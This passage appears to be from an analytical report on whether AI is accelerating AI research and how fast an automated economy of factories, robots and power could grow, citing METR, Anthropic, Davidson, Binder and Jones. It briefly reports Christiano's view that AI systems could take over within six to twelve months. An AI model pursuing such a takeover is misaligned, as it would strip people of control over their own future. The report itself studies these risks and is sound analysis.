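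The result surprised well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised by their surprise, because the companies had been saying much the same thing for some time.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, researchers must find better methods three times as fast to double the total. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part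 in the assessment, allowed for a speedup of two to three times.

Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ = 1, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settled on roughly ten times the labour. She described this as a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days of work done for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff told the company that AI made them about twelve times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But people are not very good at judging their own productivity, and Cotra's estimate depends on the value of σ she assumed.

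If METR is right about the cause, these figures count against the most pessimistic version of the computing-power objection. At σ = 0.5, research effort could never more than double, which makes a threefold speed-up in finding better methods very hard to explain. But ten times the labour gives a speed-up of about three both at σ = 0.83, where research effort can reach at most 32 times its old level, and at σ = 1, where it has no ceiling. The evidence so far fits these two cases about equally well.

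### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, automated research is a plausible cause of a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration looks likely. It also meets the threshold if a model could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic said in November that its newest model didn't seem close to being able to do this.

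The company changed its public position within about two weeks, in the documents it had to file before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that it had already noticed one late, and around the same time it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

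A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful. But it also has a legal duty not to mislead investors, and admitting that it might lose track of its own research is an unusual way to attract them. The larger problem is that Anthropic didn't publish the forecasts behind its decision. It didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

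Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

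It may not get easier to tell whether AI research can speed itself up within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### A doubled pace and a runaway

A loop with r below 1 can also double the pace of progress for a while. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling once a year, and AI then makes research effort ten times as large almost overnight. The next doubling takes about five weeks. If r is 0.8 and nothing else changes, each doubling after that takes 19% longer than the last. After thirteen doublings, or about four and a half years, the pace is nearly back to one doubling a year, and the software is more than 8,000 times as efficient as it was before the speedup.

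A runaway would show up as a pace of progress that keeps rising after AI has taken over the research. METR's data cover about one year at the new pace, with people still doing part of the work. That is enough to show that the pace changed, but hardly enough to show whether it is still rising.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began to train them on a large scale to reason before answering. AI agents were still too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast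 as they once did.

This is a good argument about how the speed-up began, and METR accepts that AI wasn't the only cause in late 2025. It is less convincing about the months since, because METR saw data that nostalgebraist couldn't and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. If the speed-up came from a late gain from a new training method, Anthropic's models should keep improving along a steeper but straight line, while a strengthening feedback loop should bend the line upwards in 2027.

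On 12 November, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the speed-up ruled out the strong views about bottlenecks that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he revised this to say only that the speed-up counted against the most extreme of those views. The weaker wording is better because the argument depends on METR's guess about the cause.

He divided the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress brought such a large increase in useful labour. He changed his mind only slightly about whether labour can raise total effort without more chips, and he still finds a ceiling at several times today's pace plausible. He also worries that some of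 the best methods may appear only when companies train at a larger scale, in which case researchers with a fixed number of chips would never find them. He considers a runaway more likely than he did before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

The *AI 2027* group changed its forecasts much more. By August 2026 even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected such an AI in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would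 arrive before 2028.

They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

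The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend the same year of data from the same company. New starting values also aren't enough to fix a model that gave the current situation less than a 4% chance, and the group admitted that it hadn't yet worked out what had gone wrong. It published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there might be errors. Still, progress was faster than the model predicted, so it would be strange to expect the loop to be weaker than before.

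Christiano has also come to expect very fast change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that he wants companies to pause until they are much better at alignment and security. If he is right, such systems could arrive while the world economy is still growing at its usual rate, before the four-year doubling of world output that he once expected to come first.

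## How fast could factories, robots and power supply multiply?

If AI research sped itself up tomorrow, the world would still have the same cranes, steelworks and power stations the day after. An AI might design a better bridge in a second, but someone would still have to make the steel and build the bridge. Every extra copy of the AI would also need chips, a building to house them and electricity.

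A company that builds a second factory today needs a second workforce, which it can't manufacture. If AI could control robots as well as people control their own hands, the factory could make robots to staff the next one. In this industrial feedback loop, machines build more machines, factories and power supply, which then build still more. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a set of factories that make parts for one another's machines and can together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot has to copy itself. The loop can also include chip production. In Forethought's version, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip plants and run them.

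### Output, reinvestment and wear

A simple formula gives the speed of the loop:

g = sA − d

Here g is the yearly growth rate of capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If growth is continuous, capital doubles every ln 2 / g years. The numbers below are illustrative.

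| A | s | d | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 27% | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 55% | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 86% | under 10 months |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from A. If capital produces three times as much, the doubling time falls from 4.6 years to 15 months, even if people save no more. Higher saving shortens it less, and faster wear hardly matters when A is large.

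Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so s is about 0.2. With the other figures from the top row, capital would grow by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. People could save more, but soon there would be machines with nobody to run them, and A would fall. Automation matters mainly because it would stop A from falling.

### People as the first robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing people, because robots would be scarce at first. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that an AI could watch the job and explain each next step. They estimate that this could double the average worker's output, that better management could triple the average firm's output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. They multiply these gains and round the result to a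 tenfold increase in physical output. In the paper's summary, they expect this increase within a few years.

A tenfold gain seems too high for this stage. It would take roughly ten times the materials, and a plant that already runs two shifts a day can't run ten times as many hours. It also far exceeds the fourfold gain that Davidson's own earlier model gives for unlimited thinking with today's machines. A smaller gain would still be enormous and could come before robots are available.

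Carl Shulman described a similar start in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The robot industry made only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, but carmakers produced over 60 million cars. Shulman said that was enough, by weight, for a billion human-sized robots a year. Weight is a generous measure, because a car plant has no production line for robot hands, which Shulman named as probably the scarcest part. But his comparison shows that the world already has a lot of the metalworking capacity it would need.

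### How long an automated economy takes to copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar think that once robots can do nearly all physical work, the number of robots would at first double in about a year. They reached this figure in two ways, in a paper they call a rough research note.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods was to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of capital (the note misprints both as billions). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar shortened this estimate to allow for plants running day and night under better management, then lengthened it to allow for the cost of building quickly and of the human labour the figures leave out. Their final estimate was a year or less.

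The other method was to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that matches a good worker and runs around the clock might do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes a factory that will go on making robots for years. If the robots also have to pay for new factories quickly, the doubling time rises to a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar lowered this to about a year by assuming that AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots. They trust this method less, and their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years" rather than one.

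Shulman's calculation for Patel has the same structure. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If it needs the whole return in one year, the capital cost of each robot rises tenfold. Shulman thought that mass production, better designs and free expert supervision could also cut costs about tenfold, so the number of robots would double in under a year at first and eventually within months. The two factors of ten cancel, but neither was measured. If costs fell only threefold, the number of robots would take much longer to double.

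Shulman made similar comparisons for chips and power in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. An AI chip that cost $30,000 and did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. But the chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and about $70 billion in revenue, so a year's sales at 2022 prices wouldn't have covered the cost of replacing its plants. The best solar panels already generate as much energy as was used to make them in under a year, but that figure spreads the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production. Shulman thought further progress could eventually cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

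Payback times are a poor guide to how fast the whole economy can grow. They depend on today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful, and a robot that pays for itself still needs someone to expand the mines and power stations behind it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, dealt with this by counting the whole supply chain. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the equipment each industry holds. In simplified form, he solved

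x = Mx + Rx + gCx

where x lists the output of every industry. Mx is the materials they use up, Rx replaces what wears out, and C is the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The solution is the fastest rate g at which all the industries can expand together. With a single industry this becomes g = sA − d with s equal to 1.

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the details. For plants that run around the clock with normal maintenance, the table shows how his doubling time changes as he adds costs one at a time.

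| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 months |
| Building delays | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction makes up about a fifth of output and machinery another sixth, while robot manufacturing is only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. This is why a $30,000 robot can pay for itself in six weeks while the economy takes a year to double. Binder writes in the essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly. That is hard to reconcile with the series, where the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's working hours.

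These are still the best estimates of the loop's speed, because they include the slow industries that payback calculations leave out. But they assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and ours makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects that, starting from today's mix, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If total output followed the same path, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's definition.

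Oil would run short early, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Binder found that switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth, with doubling times closer to two years than to one. His solar case assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

### Faster than a year

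Binder's main estimate keeps the production methods of 2017, which suit human workers and low interest rates. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets those methods change. An automated firm doesn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs in its vehicles. It would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be insignificant relative to the economy for nearly all of its life. Some old methods also become attractive again, because a steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one.

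With these changes, Binder gets a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. The savings on offices are easy to believe, but those from flimsier equipment are much less certain, because Binder's upper limits for them are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude that are not based on measurements.

New technology could shorten the time further. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. From such records, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would have to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, a middle value, and each of those took a year, the next three would take six months each. At that pace of acceleration, thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would take about six years. That would raise the number of humanoid robots from the 100,000 or fewer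 that companies had ever made by 2025 to roughly the largest number that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power.

By the end of that run, the robots would be doubling in less than a day. Shulman and the two Forethought researchers look to living things to check whether anything could multiply that fast. Some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in 12 hours, and duckweed takes a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have brains and bodies that move, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the shortest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

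Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly, so an economy that makes computer chips might need years to multiply. Shulman replied that much of the delay in organisms comes from finding food and learning. Farmers who supply unlimited feed can raise an enormous chicken in six weeks, and an AI can copy what it knows into a new machine immediately.

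Biology shows that matter can copy itself in days, but this tells us little about whether steel factories can. A fruit fly eats food in which most of the difficult chemistry is already done, while factories need mined copper and chips with billions of transistors etched without a fatal error. Davidson and Hadshar place their fastest speeds in a later stage, when very small machines would build things almost molecule by molecule.

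### The cost of hurrying

Doubling an industry in a month costs more than doubling it in ten years. The research group Epoch AI included this in *GATE* (2025), a computer model in which AI gradually takes over the economy's tasks. If I is the new capital that actually gets built in a year and K is the existing stock, the total cost is

I + aI² / 2K

where a is roughly the time in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra expense. Suppose a is one year. Adding 15% to the stock in a year then costs 7.5% more than the equipment alone. Building fast enough to double the stock every month makes everything cost about five times as much.

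Users of GATE choose the value of a and most of the other settings, so it is more useful for exploring assumptions than as an independent forecast. It also doesn't distinguish between manual and mental tasks, so it can't show how far robots might lag behind AI.

Delays slow growth even when money is no object. Suppose capital produces and reinvests m times its own value each year, after wear, and that new equipment starts work τ years after someone pays for it. Then

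g = m × e^(−gτ)

The faster the economy grows, the more a delay sets it back. In the table, m = 0.86 is the fast case from earlier, and m = 8.6 makes the machines ten times as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time, m = 0.86 | Doubling time, m = 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 years | 21 months | 8 months |

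With a two-year delay, machines that are ten times as good make the economy grow less than three times as fast.

Hanson's doubling time of a week to a month looks very demanding by this test. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold during a three-month delay before a new factory opened. To keep up that pace, capital would have to produce its own value about every five and a half days, or about every three weeks if the delay were one month. American factories now take about two years to produce their own value.

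Shrinking the machines might be one way to reach a monthly doubling. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks, mainly by making everything a fifth of its normal size. Many industrial processes run faster when they are smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. So a monthly doubling may be possible, but probably only after the loop has run for some years and made factories very different from today's. Starting from today's slower growth, Hanson's pattern gives one to five months, which overlaps with Binder's four to eight.

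### How fast people build now

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay between their delivery and the factory's opening is only about half the building time. For a plant built as fast as Tesla's, that delay would be about three months.

Chip plants take longer. TSMC began its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a cluster of 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory building and brought in gas generators because the grid couldn't supply enough power. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first buildings were running in September 2025, about fifteen months after construction began.

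Electricity is often the slowest part. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier, and by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several years.

Robots would have to multiply more than factories or power supply. The world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years during their booms. If humanoid robots doubled every two years, it would take 27 years to get from 100,000 to a billion. If they doubled every year, it would take 13. Price is less of an obstacle, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

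The fastest expansions on record came in wartime. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling production each year on average. Shipyards took about eight months to deliver the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, but only about six weeks for each one by 1943. Total American output took about five years to nearly double, even though the country started with millions of unemployed workers. Aircraft production grew faster partly because factories and workers switched to it from making other things.

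South Korea's capital stock once grew by about 13% a year in peacetime, according to a comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. At that rate, it would double every five and a half years, which is close to the slowest case in the table of growth rates. No whole economy has come close to doubling every year, as a single industry can.

### What AI could shorten

All of these records come from economies that had to find and train people. Shulman said a shortage of skilled staff is one of the main things holding back companies like TSMC and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They also expand cautiously because a fall in demand could leave them with idle plants. Both problems would shrink with plenty of expert AI labour and very high returns on every new plant. Robot crews could work through the night, and AI could plan deliveries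 so that crews didn't have to wait.

Buyers can also wait a long time for things that are quick to make. Binder points out that a power transformer takes about three months to make, and buyers spend the rest of a multi-year wait behind earlier orders. More transformer factories would shorten the queue. He thinks automated builders could put up most factories in three to six months.

Some steps take time however good the planning is. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure. The heat-resistant linings of furnaces also have to cure, and new catalysts need conditioning before a chemical plant can run properly. Cell cultures for biological drugs take 30 to 60 days. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to go through hundreds of processing steps. Binder assumes that AI could cut this to about a month, but finding out why a new plant's early chips fail would still take time.

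Shulman looked for a step of this kind that would rule out very fast growth and didn't find one. If a crystal takes weeks to grow, a company can grow a thousand at once or look for another material. Using a thousand furnaces increases the quantity but doesn't make the first crystal ready any sooner, so the wait stays in the equation as τ. A few weeks of curing and a month of chip processing would still allow doubling every few months, but they make doubling every week very hard to imagine.

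Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagreed about whether chips would be the worst bottleneck. One thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with today's technology, however much money went into it. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for the time chip plants take to build by starting more of them early. That works once an economy has been growing quickly for years, but it doesn't help much in the first two or three years, when every chip plant that will open is already under construction and a single company makes the key machines.

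The longest delay, the five years for a grid connection, comes mostly from studies, permits and waiting in line rather than from physical limits. Binder's fastest cases assume that governments eliminate all three.

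## Would slow tasks and slow adoption hold the economy back?

Many economists expect a slow transition, mainly because they think slow tasks hold back much of the economy. Most products depend on many tasks, so if one stays slow, speeding up the rest helps less and less. For example, a data centre full of the best chips produces nothing while it waits for a grid connection. This argument would still apply if AI research sped itself up.

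### Tasks that need one another

Imagine an economy made up of many equally important tasks, and let x be the amount of each task that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which earlier described researchers and chips, here measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is 0.5, total output Y follows a simple rule:

1/Y = the average of 1/x over all tasks

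Every x starts at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes half the tasks free and unlimited, 1/x drops to zero for those tasks and the average drops to ½, so output only doubles. An economy with endless accounting, translation and engineering design, but no more nursing or bricklaying than before, would be just twice as rich. With 95% of tasks free and unlimited, output rises 20 times, and with 99% it rises 100 times.

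Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks. Automating 99% of tasks instead of 95% multiplies output by five. If AI takes over those extra tasks within a year, the economy grows fivefold that year. If that takes forty years, growth averages about 4% a year, roughly the US rate during the postwar boom.

"Free and unlimited" is a generous assumption. If AI did only ten times as much of each task it took over, automating 95% of tasks would raise output about sevenfold, and automating all of them would raise it tenfold.

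The economist William Baumol asked why some services get more expensive as a country gets richer. Four musicians need as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in jobs that have become far more productive. Work that can't speed up therefore takes a growing share of what people spend. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also found that growth could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

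### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford and one of the three, calls the slow tasks weak links. His favourite evidence is the computer. In a passage quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that an ordinary desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at its usual pace. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides for a talk, Jones adds that information technology has stayed below 5% of American output since 1985. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

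Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. Most of the gain from automating a task comes after the switch, because machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs.

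That gap is uncertain. When the two economists assumed that ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the smallest gap consistent with the data fell from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They also calculated how much output would rise if productivity in one part of the economy became infinite. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer. They assumed that mental work as a whole earns half of all wages, or a third of total income. Unlimited mental work would then raise output by half at σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by less than a fifth, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

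The mental-work case comes close to human-level AI without robots. But in the calculation, the office workers stay idle. If they all took up manual work, the number of manual workers would roughly double, and at σ = 0.5 output would double. Spread over five years, that is growth of 15% a year. So even if economists are right about weak links, growth during the transition can still be faster than any on record, at least until the one-time gain runs out.

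Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13% in 2040 in a newer run of the fast case.

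The fast case begins with growth above 4% a year, already more than the United States has sustained lately, but critics mostly object that the model's growth is too slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that the model's ideas come from a single pool that improves every task at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no AI workers who multiply separately from other machines. And it treats people and machines as alternatives, which rules out AI helping a person do a slow task faster without taking it over.

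These are good objections, but nobody knows how much they would change the dates, and Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

### What would be left for people to do

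The obvious reply to the economists is that human-level AI, almost by definition, leaves few weak links in mental work. With capable robots as well, there would be few tasks left that machines couldn't do.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined three arguments for growth of 30% a year or more and nine against it. They judged each of the nine unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth by itself. But because any of them could still be right, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, assuming AI arrives that can do most or all tasks.

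They also noticed that the simple calculation keeps workers on the tasks AI has taken over. If AI does 90% of tasks, everyone can move to the other 10%, which then have ten times as many workers. At σ = 0.5, output then rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. The table shows how much the result depends on this move and on σ.

| Tasks AI makes free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
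|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The larger figures aren't believable as forecasts. The formula lets people, buildings and machines switch easily between tasks, but a lawyer can't become a nurse in a month. AI isn't unlimited either. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers, a small fraction of the human workforce. Still, the direction is right, because workers do move between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's one-time calculations leave this out.

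The right value of σ is harder to settle. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, well above Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, which is for how easily one task replaces another. But when wages rise, firms give more tasks to machines, which makes workers and machines look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. So 0.3 may still be correct for tasks, and at that value even a 95% automated economy is only 3.6 times as rich until people change jobs.

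Laws are one reason some tasks would stay with people even if machines could do them. A government can require a human judge, a human doctor's signature or a licensed engineer, however good the AI is. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules could hold growth down for decades, because the countries that dropped them would gain so much wealth and military power. Their example is England, which from the 1780s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers got both out of the country, along with the blueprints, and Parliament had given up the bans by the 1840s.

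That example supports their conclusion over a century but not over a decade. A leaky ban that lasts sixty years can still delay a technology by five or ten years, which is a long time compared with Hanson's three-year transition. The example also concerns one country keeping a technology from others, and it is much easier for a country to restrict AI in its own hospitals and courts.

Trust matters where mistakes are serious. If an AI sometimes invents legal precedents, somebody has to check them, and if checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, the lawyer gets at most ten times as much done. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a bad case in which unreliable AI leaves people with a quarter of all tasks and σ is only a third. Output would then rise eightfold once workers moved into those tasks. If that took twenty years, growth would average about 11% a year, which is far below their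 threshold for an explosion but far faster than any rich country has grown.

Other work requires a body in the right place. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an old person with dementia through a confused night. Rewiring mostly requires a good enough robot, and how fast those could multiply depends on how quickly factories could build them. Helping the person with dementia requires a robot that the family would accept.

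Finally, people may prefer to have a human do some tasks. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, but audiences still pay to watch people play. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5 to 10% of today's tasks. With their favoured σ of about 0.7, that would still allow output to rise at least a thousandfold.

Demand for human service would slow the economy differently from the other limits, because it comes at the end of the supply chain. A required human signature in the middle of the chain delays everything after it, but a shortage of human waiters or therapists wouldn't stop mines, chip plants and power stations from multiplying. Measured GDP might then grow slowly even as the physical economy grew very fast, because human services would account for so much of what people valued.

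### How long adoption takes

Even after a machine can do a job, it can take decades for businesses to put it to work. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920. Factories were slow to switch because it was expensive to throw away steam engines that still worked, and because they needed the new kind of building already described to get the full benefit of electric motors.

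Telephone exchanges took even longer. Almon Strowger patented an automatic one in 1891. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, began to replace its operators with machines in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, from billing to the way telephone numbers worked, so AT&T had to change all of that too. Machines also paid for themselves first in big cities, and small towns had to wait for cheaper equipment.

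Jones says electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. He also mentions self-driving cars. A robot car won a desert race held by the Pentagon's research agency in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do nearly all the driving.

Human-level AI might spread faster because it could fit into jobs as they are. AT&T had to rebuild telephone exchanges around mechanical switches, but an AI worker could read the same handbook as a new employee, use the same software and answer the same emails. A manager could try it on one job for a week and stop paying if it failed. AT&T also had little competition, whereas a company whose rivals had used AI to cut their costs by a third would have much less time to decide whether to adopt it.

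But competition works more slowly than this suggests. A new firm with 1% of its market that doubled its sales every year would need six years to supply most of the market, and a new bank or hospital would spend part of that time getting a licence. The easy kind of adoption may also bring the smaller gain, as it did for the first factory owners who bought electric motors. For example, an AI employee that sends its work to the same committee as before will still have to wait for a decision.

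For these reasons, fifty years seems too long for AI that can do nearly all mental work to change the economy, and one or two years seems too short. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is more plausible for hospitals, courts and schools than for software or advertising, where a new firm needs little permission and few buildings. The economy would then change sector by sector, and the slower sectors would take up a growing share of spending, as Baumol described.

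### What the figures show so far

More than a billion people use AI, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much work it does for them. Economic output is easier to measure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put American growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter and revised from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which had risen because of AI data centre construction and software spending.

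One good quarter is weak evidence that AI is speeding up the economy, because American growth has swung between 0.1% and 4.3% since the start of 2025. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) collects forecasts that put the last quarter of 2026 at 2.9%. Building a data centre also adds to GDP, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. The spending does show what AI firms believe. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation that their investment plans make sense only if they expect a boom, although the calculated size of that boom depends on strong assumptions about market power and the cost of building quickly.

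Productivity, or output per hour of work, is the better place to look for an effect of AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, gives these figures for American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Productivity growth, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
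| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity is clearly growing faster than in the 2010s, but growth in that decade was unusually slow, and the current pace is about the postwar average. The preliminary estimate of the quarterly figure, published a month earlier, was 3.6%, so the figure may well change again. In manufacturing, where machines would have to build more machines, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This would be expected if machines were taking over tasks, but there are other possible causes.

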